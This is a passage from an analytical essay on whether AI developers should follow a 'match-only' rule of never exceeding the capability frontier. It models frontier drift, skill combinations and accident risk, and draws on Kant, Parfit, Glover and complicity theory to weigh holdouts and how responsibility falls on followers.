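The rise is proportional to the size of the errors, and real errors may well be larger than one point. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 with a 90% interval from about 159 to 166, or a standard deviation of roughly 2 points. Independent errors of that size would raise the frontier by about 14 points over six rounds. If each round lasted two months, the frontier would rise as fast as it does now, even with every developer trying to follow the rule. This comparison is rough because Epoch AI's interval measures uncertainty about a finished model's score, not how far a developer misses its target. Developers that rely on the same benchmarks probably also share some of their errors, which slows the rise.

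A simple fix is to aim below the frontier. The effect for five developers with errors of one point is as follows.

| Target | Average rise per round | Average rise over six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly at the frontier | 1.17 | 7.0 |
| 1 point below | 0.35 | 2.1 |
| 2 points below | 0.04 | 0.2 |

A margin of two standard deviations almost stops the drift. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin would be 4 points, or a bit more than three months of progress at the present pace. That seems acceptable for a developer that was willing to stop at the frontier anyway.

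A margin doesn't help if a developer can choose which score to report. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently AI systems learn new skills, when it ran with supporting software that isn't available to rival developers. With the test's neutral software it scored 62.7%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A company that wanted to advance could report the lower figure to claim that it had only matched the frontier. Scores on Epoch AI's index can also shift by a few points later, because Epoch recalculates the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, according to Globaia. A model that exactly matched the frontier at its release might therefore turn out later to have exceeded it. Developers would at least have to agree on one measure and on how to run it.

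### Matching several skills

Capability is made up of separate skills, and the rule's effects depend on how it treats them. For example, developer X might score 10 on one skill and 6 on another, written (10, 6), while developer Y scores (6, 10).

If the rule applies to each skill separately, X may raise its second score to 10, because Y has already reached 10 there, and Y may raise its first score to 10 to match X. Both can end up at (10, 10), after which neither may improve on either skill. With more skills the outcome is similar, and the highest starting score on each skill is the most any developer can reach.

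Neither developer takes the lead on a skill along the way, but a model at (10, 10) is new. Suppose a serious cyberattack requires both finding software flaws and working unsupervised for a long time. A model that is excellent at one and mediocre at the other may be fairly harmless. The lower of the two scores would then be the better guide to danger, and it rises from 6 to 10 even though both developers follow the rule.

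Developers could apply the rule to the average score instead. X and Y both average 8, so neither may build (10, 10). But the average permits advances on a single skill. A third developer at (4, 4) could put all its effort into the first skill and reach (12, 4), which also averages 8. It would have raised the highest score on that skill from 10 to 12 without giving anything up. The two versions forbid different models:

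| New model | Rule for each skill | Rule for the average |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 8) | allowed | allowed |
| (10, 10) | forbids nothing here | forbidden |
| (12, 4) | forbidden | allowed |
| (11, 9) | forbidden | forbidden |

Applying both limits at once would rule out everything in the table except (8, 8). It would stop X and Y from combining their strengths and stop specialists from raising the best score on one skill.

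The leading models of 2026 have uneven strengths. Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's overall index with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. But Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. A rule that matched each skill separately would let OpenAI gain 3 points in software engineering, although it already had the best overall model. A rule that matched overall scores would stop OpenAI from raising its overall score but let Anthropic gain 2 points, which it could do by extending its lead in software engineering.

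Later models showed a similar pattern. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields but found it bad at software engineering. The same month, Fable 5.2 led a different index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Under a rule based on an overall score, which model's developer had to wait would depend on the index used.

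A rule for each skill also stops progress only on the skills that somebody measures. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) took tasks from Epoch AI's own work and gave them to the two models that topped its index. Neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. Models could therefore become much more useful at real work, and perhaps more dangerous, without any benchmark score on the list changing.

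### Which versions restrain developers

Applied to developers A to E for one year, with everyone obeying, the versions give these results.

| What developers match | Best model after one year, starting from 100 |
|---|---|
| Every existing model, without error | 100 |
| Released models only | 100 in public, up to 115 internally |
| Rivals' expected next models | anywhere from 100 to 114 |
| The previous maximum pace of 15 | up to 115 |
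| Existing models, with one-point errors and six rounds | about 107 on average |
| Existing models, skill by skill | no higher on any measured skill, but better combinations |

Matching expected models does not reliably restrain developers, because it permits whatever they already believe will happen. A pace rule only prevents acceleration. A rule for released models limits what people can buy, which helps against misuse but does little about the risks inside the companies. The other two versions do restrain developers. Errors can raise the frontier quickly, but a safety margin prevents most of that rise, and the gains from combining skills end once a developer has matched the best score on each skill. A developer that wants the rule to stop the frontier from advancing should therefore apply it to every model it trains, compare those models only with ones that already exist, and aim slightly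 below them.

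## Whether a rule must be one that everyone could follow

Universal adoption of the match-only rule would freeze the frontier, and some people would take this as proof that no developer should follow the rule in the first place. A follower, they would say, relies on somebody else to do what it refuses to do itself. Set out in steps, the objection is:

1. A developer may follow a rule only if every developer could follow it.
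2. If every developer followed the match-only rule, the rule's purpose would fail.
3. So no developer may follow the match-only rule.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises as stated, because every developer *can* follow the rule, even if doing so achieves nothing. The objector needs to start from the stronger premise that a developer may follow a rule only if every developer could follow it and still achieve its purpose. Immanuel Kant's ethics contains a similar premise.

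### Kant's test

Kant held that people should act only on maxims that they could at the same time will to be universal laws. A maxim is roughly the policy behind an act. To apply the test, one imagines everybody acting on the maxim and checks whether a contradiction results.

Kant's clearest example is a man who needs money and promises to repay a loan, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need did this, lenders would laugh at such promises, and nobody could borrow money by making one. This is a contradiction in conception, because the man's plan makes no sense in a world where everybody has the same plan. Refusing to help others involves a contradiction in the will instead. People can imagine a world in which nobody helps anyone, but a person who willed that world would give up help that he will need for his own ends. Kant connected the first kind of contradiction with strict duties, and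 the second with broader duties that leave people some choice about how much to do.

Philosophers disagree about what "contradiction" means here. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, compares three readings. On the logical reading, the act becomes inconceivable, as when promises disappear because nobody accepts them. On the teleological reading, the maxim clashes with a natural purpose or with a harmony of human purposes. On the practical reading, which Korsgaard defends, the person's own purpose would fail. The borrower intends to get cash with a false promise, but he also wills a world in which false promises don't produce cash.

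Her main argument for this reading comes from Kant's account of means and ends. To will an end, rather than merely wish for it, is to see oneself as bringing it about, which involves using some means. A person who wills the end and also wills that the means stop working therefore contradicts himself. The practical reading also handles some violent acts that the logical reading can't. Killing, unlike promising, doesn't depend on a social practice, so it remains possible however many people do it. But someone who murders a rival to get a job wants to keep the job, and he couldn't count on keeping it if everybody got jobs that way.

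### Two reasons for matching

On Korsgaard's reading, a maxim must include its purpose, so two developers can behave identically and still get different results when their maxims are tested. One might match to stay at a moving frontier (the keeping-up maxim), and the other to avoid raising the frontier (the restraint maxim).

The keeping-up maxim fails Korsgaard's version of the test. If every developer only matched, the frontier would stop moving, and matching would no longer be a way to keep up with a moving frontier. The maxim would pass on the logical reading, because a world where all developers match is easy to imagine. Korsgaard thinks her version identifies acts that work only because they are exceptions. Cheating on an entrance exam depends on others getting in another way, and if everyone cheated, colleges would stop using the exam. Matching similarly depends on some developers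 not following.

The restraint maxim passes, because if every developer only matched, the frontier would stay put, which is what a developer following the maxim wanted. A much older dispute has the same structure. The nineteenth-century philosopher F. H. Bradley objected that "succor the poor" would fail Kant's test, since there would be no poor left if everyone helped them. Korsgaard replies that the purpose of helping is to relieve poverty, and a world without poverty satisfies that purpose even better.

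Actual motives are harder to classify. A developer that matches to do safety research might want to study the most capable existing systems, which a freeze allows, or future systems that are more capable, which it doesn't. Korsgaard discusses a similar problem with people who become doctors to earn a living, and she recommends specifying what they want from the profession. Few developers want to be at a moving frontier for its own sake, so whether their maxim passes depends on why they want to be there.

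A critic might instead look for a contradiction in the will. Korsgaard suggests that some purposes belong to the will as such, including its effectiveness in pursuing ends and its freedom to adopt new ones. A permanent freeze would deny people tools that could serve many ends, such as medical research. But people would keep every capability that developers had already reached, and a system that nobody could control might damage their effectiveness far more than a freeze would. Even if the critic were right, the result would be a broad duty to support progress in some way, not a duty to build the world's most capable model.

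Universal adoption therefore defeats the purpose of the keeping-up maxim but not that of the restraint maxim. It is also doubtful that this failure alone makes the keeping-up maxim wrong. In lectures on Kant, the philosopher Derek Parfit (2002) considered why false promises seem objectionable, and one natural explanation was that they exploit other people's conscientious self-restraint. A follower benefits from a holdout's *lack* of restraint. If developers should avoid leading, as supporters of the rule believe, then the follower isn't exploiting anyone's good behaviour. Korsgaard concedes that Kant's theory is least helpful and least plausible when other people have already introduced evil. A developer with a reckless rival ahead of it is arguably in that position.

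Parfit also thinks it is a mistake to judge an act by the agent's policy or deeper aim. An egoist who saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward acts on the maxim "Do whatever would be best for me". That maxim fails Kant's test, but the egoist does nothing wrong by saving the child. Likewise, a developer does nothing wrong by declining to build the world's best model, even if it hopes to keep up with the frontier rather than slow it.

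### Harmless rules that fail

Many innocent maxims fail the strengthened premise. In an example that philosophers usually credit to Barbara Herman, someone plays tennis on Sunday mornings because the courts are empty while the neighbours are at church. If everyone did this, the courts would be full. In another, from Onora O'Neill's *Acting on Principle* (1975), a collector buys clockwork trains but never sells them. If everyone did this, there would be no trains for sale.

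Parfit's examples are even closer to the match-only rule. They include "Never take the first slice", "Don't speak until others have spoken" and a driver's policy of always waiting for the other car to pass on a narrow road. If everyone followed these maxims, nobody would eat the cake, start the conversation or finish the journey. Parfit adds that this doesn't make it wrong to act on them. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the people waiting for cake presumably want it, whereas some supporters of the match-only rule would be happy if no developer advanced the frontier.

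Kantians have tried to solve this problem in several ways. *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* (2015) argues that the familiar examples fall into three groups, and that each group stops being a problem once the maxim is properly stated or properly tested. One method is to add a condition. The tennis player's maxim might become "play on Sunday morning if a court is free". Everyone could hold that maxim, even though most of them would find no free court. The match-only rule already has such a condition, because it lets a developer catch up if somebody else has gone ahead. Every developer could adopt the rule and never have occasion to use it.

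O'Neill's solution is to test a maxim together with its contrary, a maxim that can't be universal at the same time as the first. If the maxim passes and the contrary fails, acting on the maxim is obligatory. If both fail, acting on either is permissible. "Buy trains but never sell them" and "sell trains but never buy them" both fail, so people may collect trains or deal in them. The natural contrary of matching is always having the best model, which can't be universal either, because two developers can't both be ahead of everyone else. By O'Neill's method, a developer may therefore act on the matching maxim.

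However, that result depends on which contrary the keeping-up maxim is tested against. *On the Expressive Limits of Kant's Universalizability Tests* argues that O'Neill's method leads to contradictions because a maxim has many contraries, and the same act can be permissible against one and forbidden against another. Besides leading or following, developers could stop building more capable models altogether, and everyone could do that. When the keeping-up maxim is paired with stopping, it is forbidden.

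The policy of always leading also shows how much depends on the exact question one asks about universal adoption.

| Policy | Could every developer obey it at once? | If everyone adopted it, who would achieve its purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Always have the best model | no | at most one developer at a time |
| Match, to stay at a moving frontier | yes | nobody |
| Match, so as not to raise the frontier | yes | everyone |

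If a rule must be one that all developers could obey, "always lead" fails and matching passes, whether the aim is restraint or keeping up. If everyone must also be able to *succeed*, only matching for restraint passes. Parfit attributes a weaker requirement to Kant, under which a maxim fails only if universal acceptance would make success impossible for everyone. "Always lead" then passes, because somebody would win the race, but matching to keep up fails. It would be strange if developers were morally allowed to race for first place but not to follow closely in second.

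Parfit rejects both requirements as tests of right and wrong, calling Kant's criterion "either much too weak or much too strong". If everyone must be able to succeed, it is wrong to act on "Win an Olympic gold medal" or "Become a doctor", since we can't all do so. But if a maxim fails only when nobody could succeed, self-interested killing passes, because some murderers would still get what they wanted.

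### When "what if everyone did that?" is a fair question

The ordinary question behind Kant's test can still be a good one. Marcus Singer's *Generalization in Ethics* (1961), which also supports something like Korsgaard's practical reading, examines the argument that if the consequences of everyone doing something would be undesirable, nobody ought to do it. Singer held that this argument doesn't apply when the consequences of *nobody* doing it would also be undesirable. For example, if everyone farmed, nobody would make clothes or build houses, but this doesn't show that farming is wrong, because if nobody farmed, everyone would starve.

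Some people think that a permanent freeze would be bad because it would forgo large benefits, but that a race in which every developer tried to lead would also be bad. For them, Singer's restriction blocks the objection to not leading. People who would welcome a freeze have no reason to raise that objection. Only people who think a freeze would be bad and a race would be fine can still raise it, and their disagreement with the rule's supporters is really about the dangers of AI.

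Singer also excluded arguments that one could repeat for any arbitrary detail. The courts would overflow if everyone played tennis at ten on Sunday, but if that made it wrong to play at ten, it would be wrong to play at every other hour too.

Parfit says Kant's formula works best when three conditions hold: many people could act in the same way, each act has roughly the same effects however many people act that way, and those effects fall on people roughly equally. The match-only rule violates the second condition. In the earlier example of developers A to E, four adoptions might change nothing while the fifth stopped the frontier from advancing. So we can't learn much about the value of one developer adopting the rule by imagining that all of them do.

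Pollution and overfishing are much better cases for the formula. Each person does so little harm to any other that it seems not to matter, but nobody could rationally will that everyone act that way. A developer reasons like a polluter if it excuses its own advances because one company adds little to the total risk. "What if everyone did that?" is probably a better question for that developer than for a follower.

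### What the rule permits when someone breaks it

The objection so far has been that the rule would fail if everyone followed it. A more serious problem is that considering only the case where every developer follows the rule makes it look better than it is, because that case leaves out what the rule allows when some developer doesn't follow it.

This problem is best known from discussions of rule consequentialism. In its simplest form, the theory holds that people should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit raised what he called the ideal world objection. His example was pacifism, the rule that one should never use violence. If everyone obeyed it, the world would be peaceful, but because some people are violent, obeying it would leave the weak undefended.

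Podgorski explains in *Wouldn't it be Nice?* (2018) that adding an exception doesn't help the simple theory. The rule "be a pacifist unless someone is violent first, in which case defend yourself and others" is far more sensible than unconditional pacifism. But Parfit noticed that replacing the ending with "kill as many people as you can" gives the same result under universal compliance, because nobody would be violent first and the exception would never apply.

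The match-only rule has the same structure because it forbids developers from raising the frontier but allows them to follow if someone else does. Suppose developers consider two alternatives to it, and people again regard 160 points as the dangerous level. All three rules would keep the frontier at 100 if all five developers complied, and their results would differ only if someone didn't.

| Rule | If all five comply | If A ignores it |
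|---|---|---|
| Never exceed 100, whatever others do | frontier stays at 100 | A reaches 160 after four years, alone |
| Match, never lead | frontier stays at 100 | A reaches 160 after four years, and all five may be there within about seven and a half |
| Never lead, but if anyone does, drop all safeguards and race | frontier stays at 100 | as above, but without safeguards |

Anyone who judged these rules by universal compliance alone would have to call them equally good. With A outside the agreement, they are nowhere near equally good. The match-only rule doesn't force the others to follow A, but it contains no point at which they *have* to stop. However dangerous A's next model is, the others' ceiling rises with it. (Whether a follower shares the blame for what happens then is a further question.)

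So the original objection is about the wrong case. The rule promotes restraint most when every developer adopts it, but a developer considering it today has to worry about holdouts.

### Repairs to the theory, and one to the rule

Rule consequentialists have mostly responded by judging rules at lower levels of compliance. Podgorski reviews four proposals:

- Richard Brandt and Brad Hooker judge a rule at one fixed rate below 100%, which Hooker sets at 90%.
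- Holly Smith described a version, which she didn't ultimately endorse, that judges each rule at whatever rate suits it best.
- Michael Ridge takes a rule's average results over all rates.
- Parfit favoured the rules that do best at *every* rate.

Smith's version wouldn't help here, because the match-only rule restrains the frontier most at full adoption and could still be judged there. The other three versions do account for holdouts, but the acceptance rate alone can mislead because it leaves out who the holdouts are. If four of the five developers comply, the frontier rises by 8 points a year when E is the holdout and by 15 when A is. Podgorski makes the same point with a rule that the richest tenth of people should give half their income to charity. Ninety per cent acceptance has very different effects depending on whether the remaining tenth are the richest people or the poorest.

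Another problem with Parfit's version is that there may be no rule that is best at every rate. A rule of stopping at 100 does better than matching if the main danger is that many organisations hold dangerous models. Matching might do better if A is going ahead anyway and the followers use their models to learn how to control A's. Which rule is better could easily change with the number of holdouts.

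Another of Hooker's answers is that a good moral code would include a rule to avoid disaster. Developers could borrow this idea by matching the frontier only up to the level at which their own safeguards are adequate. If B, C, D and E could each control a model of up to 130 points, they would follow A to 130 and stop. This limit would change nothing if every developer adopted the rule, but if A held out, four fewer developers would end up with a model at 160.

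Podgorski denies that an avoid-disaster rule saves the *theory*. A code that told people to follow their ordinary rules even when this led to disaster, and to avoid disaster otherwise, would do just as well if everyone complied, because these disasters arise only when somebody disobeys. This seems right, but it is not an objection to the stopping point, which developers have good reason to add because A exists.

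Podgorski thinks the deeper mistake, beyond unrealistic optimism about compliance, is to decide what one person should do by evaluating worlds that this person has no power to bring about. He imagines one device that will produce endless benefits if everyone does a jumping jack at noon, and another that will destroy the universe if anyone does a jumping jack while some people refuse. Some people are refusing, but a theory that judges rules by universal compliance still tells you to do the jumping jack, or at least permits it. Moving the test to 90% compliance changes little, because the devices could respond at 90% instead.

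Podgorski argues that a theory that gives weight to both the imagined worlds and the actual one faces a dilemma. If the actual consequences of an act can always override the rule, the theory risks becoming the view that people should do whatever has the best consequences. Rule consequentialists wanted to avoid that view, partly because it permits breaking a promise whenever doing so is slightly better overall. If the actual consequences can't override the rule, the theory may still require something disastrous because of what happens in the imagined worlds.

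The criticism also applies to Kantians. *Solving the ideal worlds problem* groups them with rule consequentialists and contractualists as holders of "pattern-dependent views", which base moral facts on facts about how groups behave. On Korsgaard's reading, a maxim fails if its purpose could not be achieved in a world where everyone adopted it, so strange features of that world could affect whether it fails.

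For AI developers the features needn't be very strange. Small random errors would keep raising the frontier even if every developer aimed exactly at it. In that world, the keeping-up maxim would pass Korsgaard's test and the restraint maxim would fail it, reversing the verdicts. It is hard to believe that whether B may match A's model next month depends on how accurately developers would aim in a situation that may never arise.

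One reply is to consider only normal worlds, without special devices. Podgorski calls this ad hoc, and measurement error is normal anyway. Another reply is to require that the maxim's purpose would *necessarily* fail. But then hardly any maxim is ruled out, because one can nearly always imagine circumstances in which the purpose would succeed.

A Kantian could also define "everyone" more carefully. Parfit notes that the word covers only the people to whom a maxim applies, so "Care for my children" concerns only parents. "Catch up when a rival has gone ahead" would then concern only developers that are behind. If all of them caught up, the leader would still be free to advance, and even the keeping-up maxim would pass. This answers the original objection, but it would not stop developers from following A to 160.

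Parfit points out another weakness in Kant's formula, which is that a maxim can suit everyone who acts on it while harming other people. A racist hotel owner during segregation could happily have willed that every hotel owner exclude black guests. AI developers might likewise will that all of them keep up with the leader, if they expected most of the profits while the public bore much of the risk.

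Parfit discusses a revision by Thomas Scanlon that avoids this by testing a rule against what *everyone* could rationally will, including people who don't build AI. Those people might accept followers that stop where their safeguards stop, but it is much harder to see why they would accept followers with no stopping point.

Podgorski accepts imagining universal compliance only as a way to assess a shared practice or institution, and only if we don't assume that a good result automatically permits each individual to act that way. People drafting an agreement for all developers can therefore reasonably ask what would happen if everybody complied, although they should also ask what would happen if somebody didn't. A single developer that is behind a holdout has to consider who is actually still advancing, how dangerous the leader's model is, and what difference one more model like it would make.

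## Whether following leaves responsibility with the leader

Suppose developer A releases a model at 110 points and developer B then matches it. B can claim that its model makes no difference, because anyone who wanted that capability could already get it from A. B can also argue that if things go badly, the blame belongs to A, which chose to go there first. Much of the match-only rule's moral appeal comes from this "it exists anyway" defence.

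The defence is persuasive partly because "responsible" can mean several things. B might be responsible because:

- it was the first to reach the new level;
- it made a difference, in that things would have gone better if it had acted otherwise;
- it contributed to a harm that several developers caused together, even if none of them made a difference alone;
- its own product caused the harm.

Obeying the rule guarantees only that the follower is never first. Whether the follower makes a difference to a harm, or contributes to one that several developers cause together, depends on the harm. But the follower is always responsible for its own product, because the leader doesn't decide how the follower trains, safeguards or sells its model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on what safeguards its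 developers put in place and how they test them. This applies to later developers as much as to the first.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined an argument similar to the follower's defence. A scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but correctly points out that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover noted that a hired killer could use the same excuse. Most people wouldn't take it seriously from a killer, yet it is hard to refute, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results.

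Bernard Williams described an even harder case. George, a chemist with young children, urgently needs work but strongly opposes biochemical warfare. An older colleague tells him about a job in a laboratory that does research for it. If George refuses, his family will miss out on the income, and the job will go to a candidate with no scruples, who will pursue the weapons research with much more zeal and probably speed it up.

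Both chemists' excuses rely on there being a single vacancy. If George takes the job, the keener candidate doesn't get it. Cautious developers can easily see themselves as George, but B doesn't take anyone's place by matching A. If B declines, no one replaces it, and one fewer organisation has a model at 110. B's excuse that A has already done it is therefore weaker than the chemists' excuse that someone else will do it instead.

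A follower could reply that it does partly displace its rivals, because customers and skilled staff are limited. This is probably the best use of George's case. If B is more careful than A and takes half of A's customers, fewer people will use A's model. But the argument depends on B being more careful, which the match-only rule doesn't require.

Glover's own answer to the scientist considered side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful research that the other applicants might not have done. Refusing on principle may slightly improve the moral climate among his colleagues, and it lets him campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works as slowly as he can, the habit of deceit may spread to the rest of his life. Small effects can also build on each other in what Glover called spirals, as when a party loses votes,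 looks hopeless and then loses more.

The same could happen among developers. If B matches A, C may find it harder to justify staying behind, and D harder still. But Glover admitted that side effects don't always favour refusal. A scientist with little influence, a large family and no other prospects might do better to take the job. A small developer is in a similar position if nobody would notice it holding back, but a refusal by one of the best-known companies could have considerable effects.

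Williams objected to deciding such cases by results alone. According to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a page of course notes, he thought utilitarianism makes people responsible for too much, including what others do, and that thinking like a utilitarian is incompatible with keeping one's integrity. His first objection supports a cautious developer that refuses to build, because A is then responsible for what it does next. But it counts against a developer that builds and then blames A. If people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, B is responsible for its own model even if A built one first.

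### Votes, beans and accidents

Whether a matching model "adds nothing" depends on how the harm grows. Glover separated two kinds of threshold. An election has an absolute threshold, because a candidate with 999 votes loses to one with 1,000, and a vote affects the result only if it changes who wins. A power shortage has the other kind. One person's heater might lengthen everybody's blackout by a hundredth of a second, which nobody would notice, but the harm is real and grows with each heater.

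Glover used a thought experiment to show why unnoticeable harms count. 100 hungry bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. No bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it.

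Some harms from a new frontier model come with the first release, and a matching model adds little to them. The leader's release shows rivals what is possible, and the follower's model can't show them again. If the leader's model has already taught criminals a dangerous technique, the follower's may teach them nothing new. The follower's defence is strongest for harms of this kind. But each additional model usually adds to the harm from accidents, thefts and misuse.

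Suppose five developers each deploy a model at 110 points, and each model has an independent 2% chance of causing a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident is

$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%$$

If A had deployed alone, the chance would have been 2%. The other 7.6 percentage points come from four developers that never raised the frontier. Even the last of them to deploy adds about 1.8 points, nearly as much as A.

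In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that people shouldn't ignore even tiny chances when the stakes are very high or when they take the chance very many times. If many nuclear reactors each had many components, and each component had a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically, a catastrophe would happen fairly soon. AI developers also repeat their risks. With a 2% risk per model, the total risk over five generations would be about 40% with five developers, compared with 9.6% for A alone.

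But failures are unlikely to be fully independent. Developers use similar training methods, and a trick that gets around one company's safeguards may work on another's. Suppose half of each developer's 2% comes from a flaw that all five models share, and that this flaw causes an accident either at all five developers or at none.

| Source of each developer's 2% risk | Chance of at least one accident | Average number of accidents |
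|---|---|---|
| Separate flaws | 9.6% | 0.10 |
| Half from a shared flaw | 5.9% | 0.10 |
| Entirely a shared flaw | 2.0% | 0.10 |

Correlation makes it less likely that any accident happens, but the average number of accidents stays the same because they now come in groups of five. If one accident would be so bad that four more would hardly matter, followers with the same flaw as the leader add almost no harm. If each accident does separate damage, the followers add as much harm as before, and five accidents at once might overwhelm the people who have to deal with them.

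One advantage of following is that followers who deploy six months after A can fix shared flaws that show up in A's model during that time. With half the risk shared, this would cut the average number of accidents from 0.10 to about 0.06. But the flaws have to appear early enough, and the followers have to be willing to wait.

The example also assumes that every developer adds a full 2%. If the risk depends only on how much people use the models, and the five developers divide A's customers, the total stays at about 2%. It would fall to about 1.5% if a follower whose model is half as risky for the same use took half of A's customers. This version of George's argument suits AI better. It probably holds for some kinds of misuse, but it doesn't hold for theft or for accidents in testing, because each developer has a complete model to guard, however few customers it has. Cheaper and better products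 may also attract new users instead of dividing the existing ones.

### Harms that one model is enough to cause

Suppose a criminal group will attack hospitals with whichever frontier model it can get, and either A's model or B's would be enough. B can say that the attack would have happened without its model, but A can say the same about its own.

Parfit thought it was a mistake to consider only the effects of single acts when several people cause harm together. If X and Y shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, neither made a difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit proposed that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. The set contains the acts of the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

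This test favours a genuine follower. In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y knows this and saves someone else's life in a way that unavoidably kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Y would not have done this if X hadn't used the poison, so X, acting alone, could have prevented the death. Parfit calls X "the real murderer".

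A developer that obeys the match-only rule resembles Y, because it wouldn't have built its model if A hadn't gone first. If A had held back, neither model would exist, so the smallest group that could have prevented the attack is A alone. Two companies that would each have advanced regardless of the other are more like the two gunmen. A company can therefore use this defence if it really was following, but not if it was trying to lead and finished second. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a company had been following or trying to lead.

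Even a genuine follower does not fully resemble Y, who saved somebody's life. A man who shot only people who were already dying, for fun, would pass the same test, and hardly anyone would excuse him. So B must also point to some good, such as the safety research that its model makes possible. Parfit's remarks about rescues make this defence harder. If four people are enough to save a hundred trapped miners, a fifth who could save ten people elsewhere should do that instead. If three other developers already do the safety research that requires a frontier model, B might achieve more by doing work that they neglect.

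Some philosophers would excuse followers more readily than Parfit does. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, doubts that anyone can solve problems of collective harm without addressing the impression that the individual's act is superfluous, so calling B a member of a harmful group may not be enough. The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) says that if everyone else is certain to cause a harm whatever one person does, that person has no reason to make a futile attempt to cooperate, and the fault lies with the others.

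That seems right if the harm really is certain. But much of this literature is about voters and shoppers, each a tiny part of a very large group. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, disputes the usual reply that even a small chance of making a large difference can be reason enough to act. B is one of only five developers, so its chance of making a difference isn't small. It can also rarely be certain what the other four will do.

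### Complicity with the leader

*B* might also share the blame for what *A* does. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) treat complicity as a contribution to somebody else's wrong. Someone who contributes knowingly is complicit even without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. In a short summary of the book, Lepora and Goodin (2017) distinguish accomplices from people who commit a wrong together, each of whom is fully responsible for the outcome. Rivals that build separate models for separate reasons don't normally count as committing a wrong together.

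B can't contribute to a model that A has already finished, but it may contribute to what A does next. Close followers might make A hurry, although this is an open empirical question. Several careful companies operating at A's level might also persuade customers and officials that the level is acceptable. Lepora and Goodin note that condoning a wrong after the fact can help the practice continue and so contribute causally to the next wrong.

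Lepora and Goodin also count contributions that turn out to be unnecessary. A back-up assassin stands ready in case the first one's gun jams. Even if the first shot kills the victim, the back-up was *potentially* essential, and they think we should judge contributions by what people could reasonably expect beforehand. A matching model is a back-up in this sense, because if A discovers its model is dangerous and withdraws it, B's model keeps the capability available.

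Lepora and Goodin consider the ways a wrong could happen, weight them by probability, and measure how central a contribution is by the share in which it is necessary. Suppose only A and B have models with a certain capability, and there is a 30% chance that A will withdraw its model. B's model is then necessary for the capability to remain available in 30% of cases. If C, D and E match the capability too, and A, C, D and E each have an independent 30% chance of withdrawing, B's model is necessary only if all four withdraw, which happens in about 0.8% of cases. Each new follower makes the others' contributions look less important, even though the followers together make the capability much harder to withdraw. A measure of individual contributions doesn't capture this joint effect, which is a good reason to keep Parfit's question about what the group does together.

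Lepora and Goodin hold that an accomplice's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for contributing, how much it contributes and how far it shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A follower usually knows what it is doing and nobody forces it to build the model, so it is highly responsible for contributing. Most of the disagreement will be about how much it contributes and how bad the wrong is. If the leader has excellent safeguards and does nothing wrong by advancing, nobody can be complicit in its advance. But people who support the match-only rule because they think leading is wrong can't easily claim that the leader did nothing wrong.

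Followers have a better defence, which is that complicity can be justified. Aid workers sometimes have to let a warlord take some of their supplies in order to feed people who would otherwise starve. Lepora and Goodin accept that contributing to a wrong may be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. But according to the summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, they think the aid workers should still recognise a lesser evil as an evil, and not deny doing wrong because their intentions are pure. A follower could likewise admit that its model adds risk and then show that its research or influence is worth it. This defence is more demanding than "it exists anyway", because somebody can check whether the research was any good.

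### When each developer blames another

The "it exists anyway" defence requires an identifiable leader. Suppose developers A and B both start with models that score 100 points, and both count a lead of up to two points as a match, perhaps because their tests aren't more accurate than that. B releases a model that scores 102. A answers with 104, B with 106, and after ten releases in total A is at 120. Neither has ever been more than two points ahead of the other's best model. A can say that B moved first, and B can say that it only matched A within the margin of error and that A then went further.

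Developers could also disagree about what moving first means. One company may start training first, another may finish first, and another may be the first to announce or release its model. When GPT-6 Astra led overall and Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, OpenAI and Anthropic could each have excused themselves by describing the other as the leader.

With two developers, both are responsible for nearly all of the climb by the test of making a difference, because either could have prevented almost all of it by declining to respond. If B had stopped at 102, A could have gone only to 104, since B's best model would have stayed at 102. With a third developer in the race, one company's refusal no longer stops the other two, so blame is harder to assign. Glover's example of the beans is a better guide in that case. A step of two points is too small for anybody to notice, but a developer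 that took five such steps has moved the frontier by ten points.

### Relying on the leader's judgement of safety

The match-only rule also changes who decides that a level of capability is safe enough. Once A goes to 110, the rule lets B go there too, whatever A's reasons were and even if B thinks 110 is dangerous. If B treats obeying the rule as all that caution requires, it leaves its most important safety decision to A, even if A is the company it trusts least.

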